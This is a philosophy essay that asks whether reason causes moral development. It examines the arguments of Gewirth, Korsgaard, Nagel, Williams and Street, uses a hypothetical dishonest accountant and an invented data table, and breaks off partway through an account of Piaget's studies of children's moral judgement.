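# Does Reason Make Us Moral? Rationality as a Necessary or Sufficient Cause of Moral Development, and Kohlberg's Account

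## What it means to say that reason causes moral development

Moral development is the growth of a person's ability to tell right from wrong and of the will to act on that judgment. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how much reason contributes. Some hold the sufficiency thesis, that a being with developed rational capacities will become moral because of them. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, building on the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, held the weaker precondition thesis, that each stage of moral reasoning requires a certain stage of logical reasoning but is not produced by it alone. Others think that moral development depends mainly on emotion, or on the understanding of other people that children acquire very early.

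Two hypothetical accountants, Clara and Daniel, are equally intelligent and passed the same exams with the same marks. Each discovers that a client has overpaid by several thousand pounds and will never notice. Clara returns the money, while Daniel keeps it and alters the books so well that no auditor will find it. Their difference shows that the kind of intelligence that exams measure does not guarantee honesty. Because both of them have that intelligence, the example does not show that Clara could have become honest without it. Whether Daniel is fully rational depends on what "rational" means.

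Philosophers would describe the pair differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) tentatively attributes to Aristotle the view that vicious and virtuous people reason in the same way and differ only in what they reason about. The virtuous person pursues true goods, while the vicious person gets sidetracked by apparent ones. On this view, Daniel reasons as well as Clara does, but towards a worse end. Immanuel Kant thought moral reasoning had its own structure. It tests whether everyone could act on the same intention, whereas prudent reasoning aims at one's own happiness. For a Kantian, Daniel has either skipped this test or ignored its result.

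### Four senses of rationality

People are instrumentally rational when they take effective means to their ends. In Way's *Instrumental Rationality*, the example is someone who decides to give up smoking, who would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to do nothing. The definition puts no limit on the ends, so Daniel clearly meets it. Way points out that the principle is hard to formulate, because nobody ought to do something wicked merely because it serves an end they happen to have. Some philosophers nevertheless think that instrumental rationality is all there is to practical rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) notes that this view appears to threaten the "rational authority" of morality. If that view is true, Daniel's dishonesty is not a failure of reason.

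Formal logical ability is skill at working out what follows from a claim, even a claim one believes is false. Piaget's logical stages describe how it grows in children. It is close to what philosophers call structural rationality, which is coherence among a person's beliefs and intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* describes someone who intends to buy groceries today and believes that this requires getting on the bike now, but does not intend to get on it. A brilliant logician could be incoherent in this way, so logical ability and structural rationality are not quite the same, though Daniel may well have both.

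General intelligence is the overall ability to learn and solve problems, which IQ tests try to estimate. It does not ensure good practical reasoning. In *Moral Rationalism on the Brain*, May describes a patient called Elliot who remained intelligent in many respects after brain surgery but lost his job because he could no longer stay on task or manage his time.

Responsiveness to reasons, or substantive rationality, is the capacity to recognise what counts for or against an act and be guided by it. A gambler's plan to bet his life savings on a horse race may be coherent even though he is ignoring excellent reasons against it. Fogal and Worsnip (2021) argue that coherence cannot be identified with responsiveness to reasons of any kind. Responsiveness also differs from being able to state the reasons. Kirkham, in a review of *The Many Moral Rationalisms*, discusses Garrett Cullity's essay on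 "stupid goodness", Cullity's term for an inarticulate responsiveness to moral reasons. Someone may see that a stranger needs help, and help for that reason, without being able to explain why helping was right.

Much of the dispute depends on this last sense. If the client's claim to the money is a reason for Daniel to return it, then he has failed to respond to a reason and is to that extent irrational, however clever he is. But the sufficiency thesis is then nearly true by definition, since "fully rational" already includes "responsive to moral reasons". *On Rational Amoralists* argues that calling amoral people irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic. A defender of the sufficiency thesis needs a sense of "rational" that does not already include the morality it is meant to explain.

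### Four outcomes

"Moral development" is just as ambiguous. In ancient ethics it meant perfecting a person's whole character. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development*, modern researchers trace people's growing competence in interpreting, judging and reasoning through moral problems, which is much narrower. When psychologists report that a teenager has advanced morally, they usually mean that the teenager's moral judgement has changed, meaning the teenager's view of what is right or wrong and the reasons given for it.

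Philosophers disagree about how closely moral judgement is tied to motivation. Chris Zarpentine describes Michael Smith's position that anyone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. This is a form of motivational internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement comes with some motivation, at least in a rational person. Zarpentine also cites Michael Stocker, who lists tiredness, apathy and despair among the ordinary conditions that can leave people unmotivated to do what they judge right.

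Conduct is what a person does. It depends on habit, temptation and opportunity as well as motivation, so a selfish accountant under close supervision may behave impeccably for decades.

Moral agency is the capacity to act on moral reasons and to be answerable for doing so. A moral agent need not be good. Daniel is presumably a moral agent, which is why his clients would blame him and not simply take precautions against him. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, define practical reason as the general human capacity for settling, through reflection, what to do. *Responsibility status of the psychopath* describes a disagreement over whether that capacity is enough to make someone morally responsible, or whether the person must also be able to grasp and respond to distinctly moral reasons.

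Four senses of reason and four outcomes give sixteen possible claims about what reason contributes, and some can be true while others are false. The claim that general intelligence is sufficient for decent conduct is false if even one person like Daniel exists. His case doesn't count against the claim that formal logical ability is necessary for sophisticated moral judgement. That claim could also be true even if such ability isn't necessary for decent conduct, because an inarticulate person may behave very well. And someone who holds that practical reason is sufficient for moral agency can cite Daniel as an example, since he deliberates and is answerable for what he decides. People often offer evidence for one of the sixteen claims as support for another, most often by drawing a conclusion about character from a finding about judgement.

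### Necessary and sufficient causes

A factor is causally necessary for an outcome if, in the world as it is, the outcome would not occur without it. It is causally sufficient if its presence brings the outcome about. Hardly any cause is sufficient on its own. Striking a match lights it only if the match is dry and there is oxygen in the room. A claim of sufficiency therefore assumes normal conditions, and its meaning depends on what counts as normal. If a defender of the claim that reason is sufficient for moral development adds "given ordinary human sympathy", sympathy becomes part of the cause, and the claim is now that reason and sympathy are sufficient together.

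Conceptual necessity comes from the meanings of words. For example, bachelors are unmarried by definition, so surveying them could not reveal a married one. A moral judgement, as defined above, includes the reasons a person gives, so a creature that cannot give reasons cannot make a moral judgement. This follows from the definition alone and is not evidence about how children develop. The precondition thesis is meant as a discovery about development, so it must be more than a consequence of the definition.

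A background condition is causally necessary for so many things that it doesn't explain any one of them. For example, people must be awake to make moral judgements, but they must also be awake to do arithmetic. May uses this point against the argument that morality rests on emotion. He reads the neuroscience as showing that twinges of feeling are necessary for all cognition, including deciding which apples to buy. If so, the need for feeling does not distinguish moral judgement from other kinds of thinking. The same objection applies to careless claims that moral development depends on reason. People use some inference to learn almost anything, so "moral development requires reasoning" is true in the same way as "moral development requires memory". The objection does not apply to Kohlberg's thesis, because it links a particular logical stage to a particular moral stage.

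Acquiring a capacity may require something that using it does not. In *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment* (2018), May allows that feelings may be required for normal moral development and for motivation, but denies that mature moral judgement requires them. So a finding that adults can make moral judgements without feeling would not show that they learned to do so without it.

### Conceptual and empirical rationalism

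The philosopher Shaun Nichols separates two claims that are both called moral rationalism. Conceptual rationalism is the claim that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so that judging an act wrong is a kind of rational judgement. Empirical rationalism is the claim that our rational faculties produce human moral judgement. Either claim could be true without the other. Reason establishes that seven eights are fifty-six, yet a child may come to believe it out of fear of a strict teacher. People can also reason carefully about etiquette, even though its rules are not requirements of reason.

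Kirkham reports four core theses of moral rationalism: that reason is the source of moral judgements, that moral requirements are grounded in practical reason, that we can know them *a priori* (without relying on experience), and that they entail valid reasons for action. Only the first, which is an empirical claim, is about causes. Someone could accept the other three and still think that children become moral by imitating their parents.

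Nichols rejects both kinds of rationalism. Neil Sinclair's review of Nichols's book *Sentimental Rules* reconstructs the case against the conceptual kind. Conceptual rationalism implies that moral judgement necessarily motivates, but an amoralist, who makes moral judgements without being motivated by them, seems possible. Rationalists usually reply that the amoralist does not really make moral judgements. Nichols says that if this were so, it would be a conceptual truth, and people who have mastered moral concepts would find it obvious, but his own undergraduates did not. Sinclair is unpersuaded. He finds no adequate explanation of why a conceptual rationalist must accept that moral judgement necessarily motivates, and he notes that even philosophers who analyse concepts through such platitudes will discard one that conflicts with the others.

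Nichols offers an alternative to empirical rationalism's account of how people come to judge harmful acts wrong. He argues that this capacity depends on knowing a rule against such acts and on an emotional response to suffering. The rule is needed because people do not treat every upsetting harm as a transgression. Sinclair objects that Nichols never makes "depends on" precise. Nichols denies that the rule and the emotion are jointly sufficient, and that a person must feel the emotion when judging. The remaining claim seems to be that the person must have felt it at some point. Sinclair thinks this may hold for hitting and hurting but doubts that it holds for morality as a whole, because many people judge tax avoidance wrong without being disgusted by it.

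His other reply is that the rule and the emotion might be enabling conditions for a judgement that is still rational. Perhaps human beings can make this kind of rational judgement only once they have had the right feelings. If a rational faculty is whatever produces rational judgements, then empirical rationalism is compatible with everything Nichols found. The reply is coherent, but on that definition disgust could count as a rational faculty if it produced moral judgements, and no experiment could count against empirical rationalism. A causal claim needs a description of reasoning that does not mention what it produces. May supplies one by defining reasoning as the formation of new beliefs on the basis of existing ones, consciously or not. His definition is wider than that of many psychologists, who reserve the word for conscious inference, so he may count a quick intuition as reasoning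 when they would not.

### A table of 100 people

Suppose researchers test 100 people on logic and morality and divide them into high and low scorers on each. The result below is invented.

| | Low morality | High morality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low logic** | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| **High logic** | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| **Total** | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Nobody in the table scores low on logic and high on morality, which fits the thesis that logic is necessary for morality. But 35 people score high on logic and low on morality, which contradicts the thesis that logic is sufficient. These conclusions hold at least for the kinds of logic and morality that these tests measure.

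A study that reports only that logical people tend to be more moral doesn't show whether the data support the necessity thesis or the sufficiency thesis. In the table, the correlation between logic and morality is about 0.47. Suppose that in a different group of 100 people, sufficiency holds and necessity fails: all 40 of the high scorers in logic are highly moral, and so are 35 of the 60 low scorers. The correlation in that group is also about 0.47.

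Even an empty cell does not prove causation, because it may be due to chance. If logic and morality were unrelated, 10 of the 25 highly moral people in the table would on average be low in logic, and finding none would be extremely unlikely. But if only 4 people in the sample had scored high on morality, all 4 would fall among the 60 good logicians by chance about one time in eight. Chance is always a plausible explanation for an empty cell when few people in the sample score high on morality.

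Age is another possible explanation. If the 40 low scorers are eight-year-olds and the other 60 are adults, then anything that increases as children grow up, even foot size, would leave the same cell empty. The test could also be at fault. If examiners give high marks only for elaborate verbal arguments, people who argue poorly cannot score high, whatever their moral insight. The same cell would also be empty if causation ran the other way. Perhaps settling disputes fairly trains people in logic, so that everyone who becomes highly moral becomes logical too. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by following the same people for years to see which ability comes first, or by teaching logic to some of them and comparing them with the rest.

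Real results are messier than invented ones. Tests misclassify people, so one or two cases in a cell that should be empty do not refute a thesis. A researcher can also fill or empty a cell by moving the line between "high" and "low".

### The main positions

Four positions recur in the dispute, and some are compatible. On the precondition thesis, logic is not enough, so emotion could supply part of what is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* distinguishes views about moral judgement from the metaphysical view that moral facts themselves refer to our feelings. An emotion-based view competes with the claim that reason causes moral development only if it is about how moral judgement comes about. Nichols thinks two elements are needed, but a child could learn the rule in his account with very little reasoning.

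| Position | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency thesis | Developed rational capacities make a being moral | Beings with developed rational capacities who do not become moral |
| Precondition thesis | Each moral stage requires a certain logical stage, which does not by itself produce it | People who reach a moral stage without the matching logical stage |
| Emotion-based views | Feelings, and not reasoning, are the fundamental cause of moral judgement | Normal moral judgement in people who have never had the relevant feelings |
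| Views on which both are needed | Neither reasoning nor emotion is enough without the other | Normal moral development in people who lack one of the two |

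## The argument that a rational agent must accept morality

The philosophers with the best arguments for the sufficiency thesis try to show that Daniel, the dishonest accountant, has made a mistake in his reasoning. To avoid making the thesis true by definition, they start from something Daniel can hardly deny, such as the fact that he acts for purposes, and try to derive moral requirements from it. Immanuel Kant, Thomas Nagel, Alan Gewirth and Christine Korsgaard each offered an argument of this kind.

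### Kant and Nagel

Kant argued that the moral law binds a rational will only because that will is rational and free. Korsgaard (1992) reconstructs his reasoning in *The Sources of Normativity*. A free will decides for itself, so nothing outside it determines its choice, and Kant counts even the person's own desires as outside it. But the will cannot choose for no reason. Reasons come from principles, so it needs a principle, which it must adopt for itself. All we know about this principle in advance is that it must be a law. Kant's categorical imperative requires the same thing, since it tells us to act only on a maxim that we could will as a law. A maxim is the policy behind an act, including both what the person does and the purpose. Daniel's is something like "I will falsify accounts when nobody can find out, in order to get richer". If everyone acted on it, nobody would trust accounts,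 and falsifying them would no longer make him richer.

Korsgaard thinks this argument doesn't show that a rational agent must accept morality, because it leaves open what the agent's law has to cover. If a person's law covers only the desire of the moment, she will act on each impulse. If it covers the interests of her whole life, she will be some sort of egoist. Only a law that covers every rational being is the moral law, which requires us to act on maxims that all of them could agree to act on together. The test of Daniel's maxim assumed that his law had to cover everyone. If it doesn't, he can follow "look after yourself" consistently all his life and still meet the argument's requirements.

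In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel tried to supply what is missing. He began with prudence, which most egoists accept. Suppose Daniel has a flight at six tomorrow morning and doesn't feel like setting an alarm tonight. He will have a reason to be awake at four, and most people would say this gives him a reason to set the alarm now, whatever he feels like doing. Nagel's explanation is that the present is only one of many equally real times. Someone who thought tomorrow's reasons had no bearing on tonight would be treating his future self as not quite real. Nagel argued that a person makes a similar mistake if he sees that someone else has a reason to be free of pain but thinks this has no bearing on what he himself should do. He fails to see himself as one person among others who are equally real.

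Korsgaard illustrates the argument with a stranger who is tormenting you. You ask, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" He realises that he would resent it, not just dislike it, and that resenting it would involve thinking his tormentor had a reason to stop. That reason would come from the fact that the stranger is a person. You are a person too, so he has the same reason to stop tormenting you.

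One weakness of the analogy with prudence is that Daniel himself will catch the flight or miss it, but he will never feel the client's loss. He can admit that the client is real and has every reason to want her money back, and still ask why that should be a reason for him. According to Korsgaard, critics always make this objection to arguments like Nagel's and Gewirth's. Consistency requires me to grant that your desires give you reasons, just as mine give me reasons, but it doesn't require me to share yours. An egoist in this sense treats each person's reasons as reasons for that person alone.

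The point about resentment somewhat weakens this egoist's position. If Daniel resents burglars, he already thinks that his interests give other people reasons, so he has to explain why the client's interests give him none. He could avoid this by giving up resentment and treating burglars as he treats bad weather. He could still lock his doors, but he could no longer complain that anyone had wronged him. Few people live like this, but it isn't obviously incoherent.

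### Gewirth's argument

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth tried to show that even this egoist contradicts himself. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. I act for a purpose.
2. Since I choose to act for it, I regard the purpose as good by some standard, though not necessarily a moral one.
3. Freedom and well-being are necessary for me to act for purposes and to succeed in general, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
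4. So I must claim a right to freedom and well-being, which means holding that other people ought at least not to interfere with them.
5. The ground of my claim is simply that I am an agent with purposes to fulfil.
6. So I must accept that every agent has the same right.

Gewirth's argument concludes with the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of the people their actions affect as well as their own. He called the rights to freedom and well-being generic because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains, they correspond to what successful agency generally requires. Every step of the argument describes what an agent has to accept from his own point of view. Gewirth claimed that an agent who denies that other agents have these rights contradicts himself, not that he had found the rights in the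 world.

The first three steps are the least controversial. "Good" in step 2 means only that the agent favours the purpose enough to act for it, as Daniel favours getting the money. He also doesn't have to value his life for its own sake. He could knowingly ruin his health, provided he understood how this would affect his ability to pursue anything else. Critics usually attack step 4 or step 6.

#### From need to right

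In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth defends step 4 by supposing that an agent, Daniel, rejects it. Daniel accepts "I must have freedom and well-being" but denies that he has a right to them. He must then also deny that other people ought not to interfere with his freedom and well-being, so he must accept that they may take them away. But this means accepting that it is permissible for him not to have them, which contradicts the statement he began with.

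The philosopher Martin Golding objected that the two statements do not conflict. "Must" here seems to state what Daniel's purposes require, while "may" is about what morality permits. A chess player who must keep her queen to win can still think her opponent is permitted to take it. Gewirth replied that both words are prudential, resting on the agent's own purposes. "Must" also expresses more than a fact about means and ends, because the agent endorses having what he needs to act. This answers the charge that the words change their meaning, and Gewirth could add that a chess player can stop caring about winning, whereas nobody can give up the conditions of all action and remain an agent. But that shows only how badly Daniel needs his freedom, not why anyone else should be obliged to respect that need.

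Golding also imagined an amoralist who never uses the word "right". He neither claims a right nor denies having one, so he never reaches the contradiction. Gewirth had already considered this objection in *Reason and Morality*. He thought it would be conclusive if an agent could do without such concepts, but he argued that no agent can. If only one act will save the amoralist's life, he will think "I ought to do it". He must then think that he ought to be free to do it, and Gewirth held that this entails, by the meaning of "free", that other people ought not to stop him. Since they ought to refrain for the sake of his needs, he must regard their restraint as owed to him, which is what it means to claim a right.

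This reply makes a doubtful step from "I ought to be free to do it" to "other people ought not to stop me". A fugitive may think that he ought to run and that the police ought to chase him. Gewirth might object that, in thinking the police ought to chase him, the fugitive uses a standard other than his own needs. But the police have their own purposes, and Gewirth has to show why a standard based on the fugitive's needs applies to them. He pointed out that slaves claim a right to freedom even when their masters do not recognise that right, so a claim can make sense even if the person who hears it rejects it. This is true, but a slave's claim is most naturally a moral one, and Gewirth needed a claim that did not already depend on morality.

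Some of his defenders argue for step 4 indirectly. They imagine that Albert cares about Brenda's need for freedom exactly as he cares about his own, and they say he would then have to grant her a right to it. Since he has only extended to Brenda the attitude he had towards his own need, they conclude that this attitude was already a claim of right. I think this overlooks who has the duty. When Albert extends his attitude to Brenda, he concludes that *he* ought to protect her freedom. His original attitude was that *he* ought to protect his own, which puts no duty on her.

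#### From my right to everyone's

Even if step 4 succeeds, Daniel might say that he has the right because he is an accountant, or because he is Daniel. Gewirth replied that this contradicts what Daniel has already accepted. If Daniel has the right only because he is an accountant, he must admit that he would lose it by changing jobs. But step 4 applied to him as an agent, and he would still be an agent. So he has to base his claim on being an agent with purposes, and his client is one too. Gewirth also argued that Daniel cannot claim a greater right because he is cleverer than she is, since people who can control their behaviour by informed choice are all equally agents in this sense.

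The usual objection is that the argument shows at most that Daniel must claim a right on the basis of his needs and, by the same reasoning, that the client must claim one on the basis of hers. Daniel can accept both and conclude that the two of them are bound to make competing claims. A critical study of Gewirth that shares the title of his book, *Reason and Morality*, argues that his appeal to universalisability (the principle that a reason that holds in one case must hold in every relevantly similar case) depends on a controversial view of reasons for action. It also argues that, on a rival view of practical rationality, nobody can show that reason requires the moral perspective without begging the question.

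Whether the objection works depends on what Daniel claimed in step 4. If his claim really put other people under a duty, then the client's matching claim puts Daniel under one, and Gewirth's argument succeeds. If it only expressed how much he needs his freedom, it generalises to the claim that everyone needs theirs. Gewirth called the right in step 4 prudential and said that it becomes moral only when the agent extends it to others. A prudential right would be enough for Gewirth's argument if it really bound other people, but it is difficult to show that an egoist has to claim a right that strong.

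In *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, Per Bauhn defends Gewirth by arguing that prudence, as Gewirth understood it, makes agents identify with the role of a generic agent, which gives them reasons to claim rights for themselves and to recognise the same rights in others. A person who thought of himself purely as an agent would have no ground for favouring himself. But Daniel will probably say that when he is being prudent he is looking after Daniel, and the argument has to show that he is mistaken.

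In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller translated Gewirth's argument into formal logic so that a computer could check it. According to *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), automated provers helped reveal and repair some minor flaws. Such a check can establish that the conclusion follows from the premises as formalized, but not that a real egoist must accept those premises, which Golding and the other critics dispute.

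### Korsgaard's argument from reflection

Korsgaard starts from the ability to step back from one's own desires. She thinks other animals simply act on their desires, but humans can notice a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act. As long as they are asking, they cannot act without an answer.

To answer, she needs a principle for deciding which desires to act on. Korsgaard argues that such a principle expresses a person's practical identity, the description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. Clara might value herself as a friend, a mother or an honest accountant. These identities give her reasons, and her obligations come from what they forbid. If she says "I couldn't live with myself if I cheated a client", she means that cheating would destroy part of who she is.

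So far, the argument allows Daniel to value himself as a man who gets rich. Korsgaard next asks why anyone needs a practical identity at all. Clara needs one because she is a reflective animal who cannot act without reasons, and this is true of her whatever her job. Her particular identities can give her reasons only if it matters that creatures like her live up to them. So if she treats anything as a reason, she must also value her own humanity, the reflective nature from which her reasons come. Korsgaard finds the same thought in Kant. We take things to be important because they are important to us, so we must take ourselves to be important. In a later paper, *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard puts it slightly differently, saying that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, we express the value that we necessarily place on ourselves.

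One can doubt this step, because the source of a status need not have that status itself. Parliament can make an act illegal without being illegal. Similarly, Daniel's choices might make money valuable to him without his having to think that he is valuable too. Korsgaard would ask why he then takes his own choices seriously, and would say that someone who saw no value in being a chooser would have no reason to do anything. But perhaps Daniel just wants the money and never asks why he should take his choices seriously.

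Even if he does value his own humanity, he may not value the client's. Korsgaard accepts that consistency alone cannot take him from one to the other. At best it would show that he owes it to *himself* to respect the client, not that he owes it to *her*. To close this gap, Korsgaard draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that there could be no language that only one person could in principle understand. Words have meaning only if it is possible to use them wrongly, and the user of a purely private language would have no way of being wrong. Korsgaard thinks that reasons are public in the same way. If I call your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will be ignoring me, and you'll probably feel that you owe me an explanation. When a student asks to see a teacher and they settle on three o'clock tomorrow, they have reasoned together and reached one decision, rather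 than two private decisions that happen to match.

This describes well how most people treat one another, but it seems weaker as an argument against Daniel, because understanding a reason is different from accepting it. He knows exactly what the client would mean by "that money is mine", and he couldn't swindle people well without understanding such things. Korsgaard anticipates the egoist's objection that she has shown only how easily people give in to pressure from others. She answers it with Nagel's argument about the tormentor, so at this point her case is only as strong as Nagel's. She adds that the tormentor must already recognise his victim as someone, since he hears words and not noise, but he can surely do that and still continue the torment.

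### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard and Gewirth both try to derive requirements from what it is to be an agent, an approach philosophers call constitutivism. David Enoch objects that a person may not care about being an agent in their sense. Someone who ignores the rules and aim of chess isn't playing chess, but he may be happy to play a similar game called "shmess", and he needs a reason to play chess instead. Enoch says someone could likewise be content to be a "shmagent", whose behavior is very like action but lacks whatever the constitutivist considers essential to it. If Korsgaard tells him that he isn't really acting unless he values his humanity, he can ask why he should want to act, and she would then need to give him a reason to be an agent.

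Constitutivists commonly reply that agency, unlike chess, is not optional. A person can stop playing chess and do something else, but doing something else is still acting. Even the shmagent who asks for a reason to be an agent is looking for reasons, which is part of what agents do. Enoch doesn't think this settles the matter, because someone who couldn't leave a game of chess might still have no reason to care about checkmate.

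*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* replies that constitutivists need no answer to the shmagent's question, because the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if nobody had any reason to be an agent. This seems right, since parents have reasons to feed their children whether or not they had a reason to become parents. The reply supports the claim that the nature of agency can give agents reasons, but it doesn't show that any of those reasons are *moral*.

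I think this is the more serious problem for the sufficiency thesis. If an agent is just someone who chooses effective means to their purposes, Daniel cannot avoid being one, but he already meets that standard. If being an agent requires valuing the humanity of everyone affected, it rules out fraud, but Daniel seems able to live without being an agent in that sense. A successful argument needs something that he cannot avoid and that also rules out what he does. Gewirth's steps 4 to 6 and Korsgaard's public reasons are attempts to provide it.

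### Internal reasons and a coherent Caligula

Bernard Williams doubted that anyone could find an argument that a rational agent must accept morality. In *Internal and external reasons*, he argues that a person has a reason to do something only if it serves some motive in what he calls the person's "subjective motivational set". The set includes loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation as well as desires, and none of these need be selfish. A person can also be wrong about his own reasons. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin thinks he has a reason to mix the contents with tonic and drink it, but he has none.

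Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen comes from a family of soldiers, and his relatives insist that he join the army, although he hates everything about military life. If they told him that there is a reason for him to enlist regardless of what he wants, they would be claiming what Williams calls an external reason. Williams argues that a person must be able to act on a reason, and that the reason must then help explain the action. A fact unconnected to Owen's motives could not explain his enlisting unless he came to believe that it was a reason. He would also have to reach this belief by reasoning well, not by being carried away by a stirring speech. But deliberation has to start from his existing motives, and none of them leads to the army. Williams concludes that statements about external reasons are probably false or confused, and that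 it is bluff to accuse Owen of irrationality.

The same argument applies to Daniel. If none of his motives would lead him, after clear thinking, to return the money, then on Williams's view he has no reason to return it. We can call him selfish or dishonest, but "the trouble with the egoistic person is not characteristically irrationality". Williams's view is about what reasons people have, and is separate from motivational internalism and from David Hume's older argument that reason alone cannot move anyone to act.

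A Kantian can accept Williams's condition and say that everybody meets it. If Korsgaard is right, anyone who deliberates at all already values his own humanity, and good reasoning will lead him from there to morality. Williams also had a broad idea of deliberation. He included imagination, which can create new desires and remove old ones, and he saw no sharp boundary between rational thought and conversion. Daniel might picture the client discovering her loss and find that he no longer wants the money. Williams therefore allowed that reasoning can make some people moral, but denied that it must do so whatever their starting point. He thought that society has good reason to bring people up with a sense of fairness, and people raised that way would have a better starting point than Daniel.

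Sharon Street defends a similar conclusion with a more extreme case, an "ideally coherent Caligula", whom she borrows from Allan Gibbard. This imaginary version of the cruel Roman emperor wants above all to make other people suffer. He has his facts right, his aims are perfectly consistent and he never makes a logical mistake. Street thinks a person's reasons depend on what follows from the values he already holds, so this Caligula has most reason to torture people. She argues that this repugnant conclusion seems less absurd once we realise how unlike any real human being he would have to be.

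It isn't always easy to tell whether an imaginary character is coherent. Street also discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pleasures and pains on every day except future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes Street's two interpretations of the example and argues for a third. On one of Street's interpretations, the man's preferences change at midnight, and on Tuesday he regrets having booked an agonising operation for that day. His earlier and later preferences then conflict. Caligula need not have this problem, since his cruelty can stay the same from day to day.

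Gewirth would say that Caligula still contradicts himself, because he needs freedom to torture people and so must claim a right to it and grant his victims the same right. The example therefore can't refute Gewirth without begging the question. But it is a clear test of his argument, because if step 4 or step 6 fails, it is hard to see what contradiction remains in Caligula's thinking.

### Why a sound argument might not make anyone moral

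If all these objections fail and Daniel's fraud is irrational, then conceptual rationalism is correct, but it doesn't follow that reasoning will make him honest. Musschenga and van Harskamp (2013), in *What Makes Us Moral?*, observe that the philosophers who looked for a justification of morality would not have stopped being moral if they had failed to find one. Their good behaviour must therefore have had some other cause. An argument like Gewirth's or Korsgaard's would make the sufficiency thesis true only if people with developed rational capacities found the argument, accepted it and were motivated by it.

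Even if rational agents are committed to accepting morality, they may never find the argument that shows it. Anyone who accepts the basic principles of arithmetic is committed to there being infinitely many prime numbers, but most people who can add and multiply never work this out. Gewirth's argument is much harder than the proof about primes, and he did not publish it until 1978.

People may find Gewirth's argument and reject it. Its critics include professional philosophers who have studied it closely and are presumably better at this kind of reasoning than most people. If the argument is sound, these critics are mistaken, and their example shows that strong reasoning ability does not guarantee that a person will accept it. If it is unsound, it could still make someone who believed it honest, so whether an argument is sound is largely separate from whether it changes people.

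People may also accept the argument's conclusion and not act on it. Gewirth wrote that when an agent claims his prudential right, there is so far "no assurance" that other people will comply. Korsgaard says that reflection has authority over us but not irresistible power. When we go against our own conclusions, we punish ourselves with guilt and regret, and we could not do that if accepting a conclusion always made us act on it.

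Even small losses at each stage add up. Suppose, for illustration, that nine out of ten people get through each one. Of 100 rational people, 90 would find the argument, 81 would accept it and about 73 would act on it. More than a quarter would not become moral in this way, although all of them had a compelling reason to.

The same gap appears in a proposal about machines. *Safety without alignment* (2023) concludes that if Gewirth is right, his principle is binding for any human being or artificial general intelligence (a machine with general reasoning ability). But a machine could still break a principle that is binding for it, and the plan Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe relies on engineers to design the machine to follow the principle.

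A defender of the sufficiency thesis can reply that nobody needs to discover the argument, because people already follow it without noticing. Stuart Toddington quotes Gewirth's summary, in which every agent "implicitly" judges freedom and well-being to be necessary goods and claims a right to them. Korsgaard says that moral agents actually ask whether they could will a maxim as a law when they deliberate. Peter Singer's image of reason as an escalator, which carries people further than they meant to go, suggests how this might happen. These are all psychological claims, and they have to account for Daniel, who deliberates a great deal. The defender could say that a *fully* rational Daniel would find the argument, accept it and act on it. That may well be true of an ideal reasoner, but it doesn't tell us how far an ordinary person's growing ability to reason will take him. If Korsgaard has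 described real deliberation correctly, children should begin to apply something like her test as they learn to step back from their own desires, and psychologists can check whether they do.

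## How Piaget and Kohlberg describe and measure moral growth

Piaget and Kohlberg studied how children reason about right and wrong by questioning them at length. They were interested in the reasons behind a child's answer, and cared little whether it was the approved one. Both thought these reasons change in a regular order as children grow up.

### Piaget on obedience and cooperation

Piaget is best known for his account of how logic develops. In his view, children pass through four stages in a fixed order. In the sensorimotor stage, babies learn about objects by handling them. From about two, in the preoperational stage, children think in words and images but judge by how things look. If someone pours juice from a wide glass into a tall, narrow one, they usually say there is more juice. At around seven they begin to use concrete operations, or logical reasoning about actual objects and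 events. They then realise that the amount hasn't changed, because you could pour the juice back. Formal operations, or systematic reasoning about hypotheses and possibilities, begin around adolescence. Seattle Anxiety Specialists' *Lawrence Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* puts the start at about eleven, but such ages are approximate.

Piaget published his main study of morality, *The Moral Judgment of the Child*, in 1932, before he had fully worked out this scheme. He began with the game of marbles. He asked boys to teach him how to play, where the rules came from, and whether children could change them. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) summarises the findings. Children under ten or eleven think that adults or God laid down the rules and that nobody can change them. Older children think that players may change a rule if everyone agrees. Piaget also told children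 about a boy who broke 15 cups while trying to help his mother and another who broke one cup while trying to steal cookies. Younger children said the first boy had done worse because he broke more cups. Older children judged by what each boy was trying to do.

Piaget used the term moral realism for younger children's tendency to treat a rule as a fact about the world that holds whatever anyone thinks or intends. He found that until seven or eight, children don't separate what has to happen from what ought to happen. They may say that the sun stays away at night because it isn't allowed out, and they see going to bed at night as much the same sort of fact. They also think someone who says something false has told a lie even if he believed it, just as someone who trips will fall however careful he was.

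Piaget thought that adults make this worse and that most parents are poor psychologists. They give orders about food, baths and bedtime without a small child being able to understand the reason for them, and the child obeys out of what Piaget called unilateral respect, the respect of an inferior for a superior. In time the child begins to obey the rule and not just the parent. She may say that lying would be wrong even if nobody punished it, but she still thinks the rule comes from outside her.

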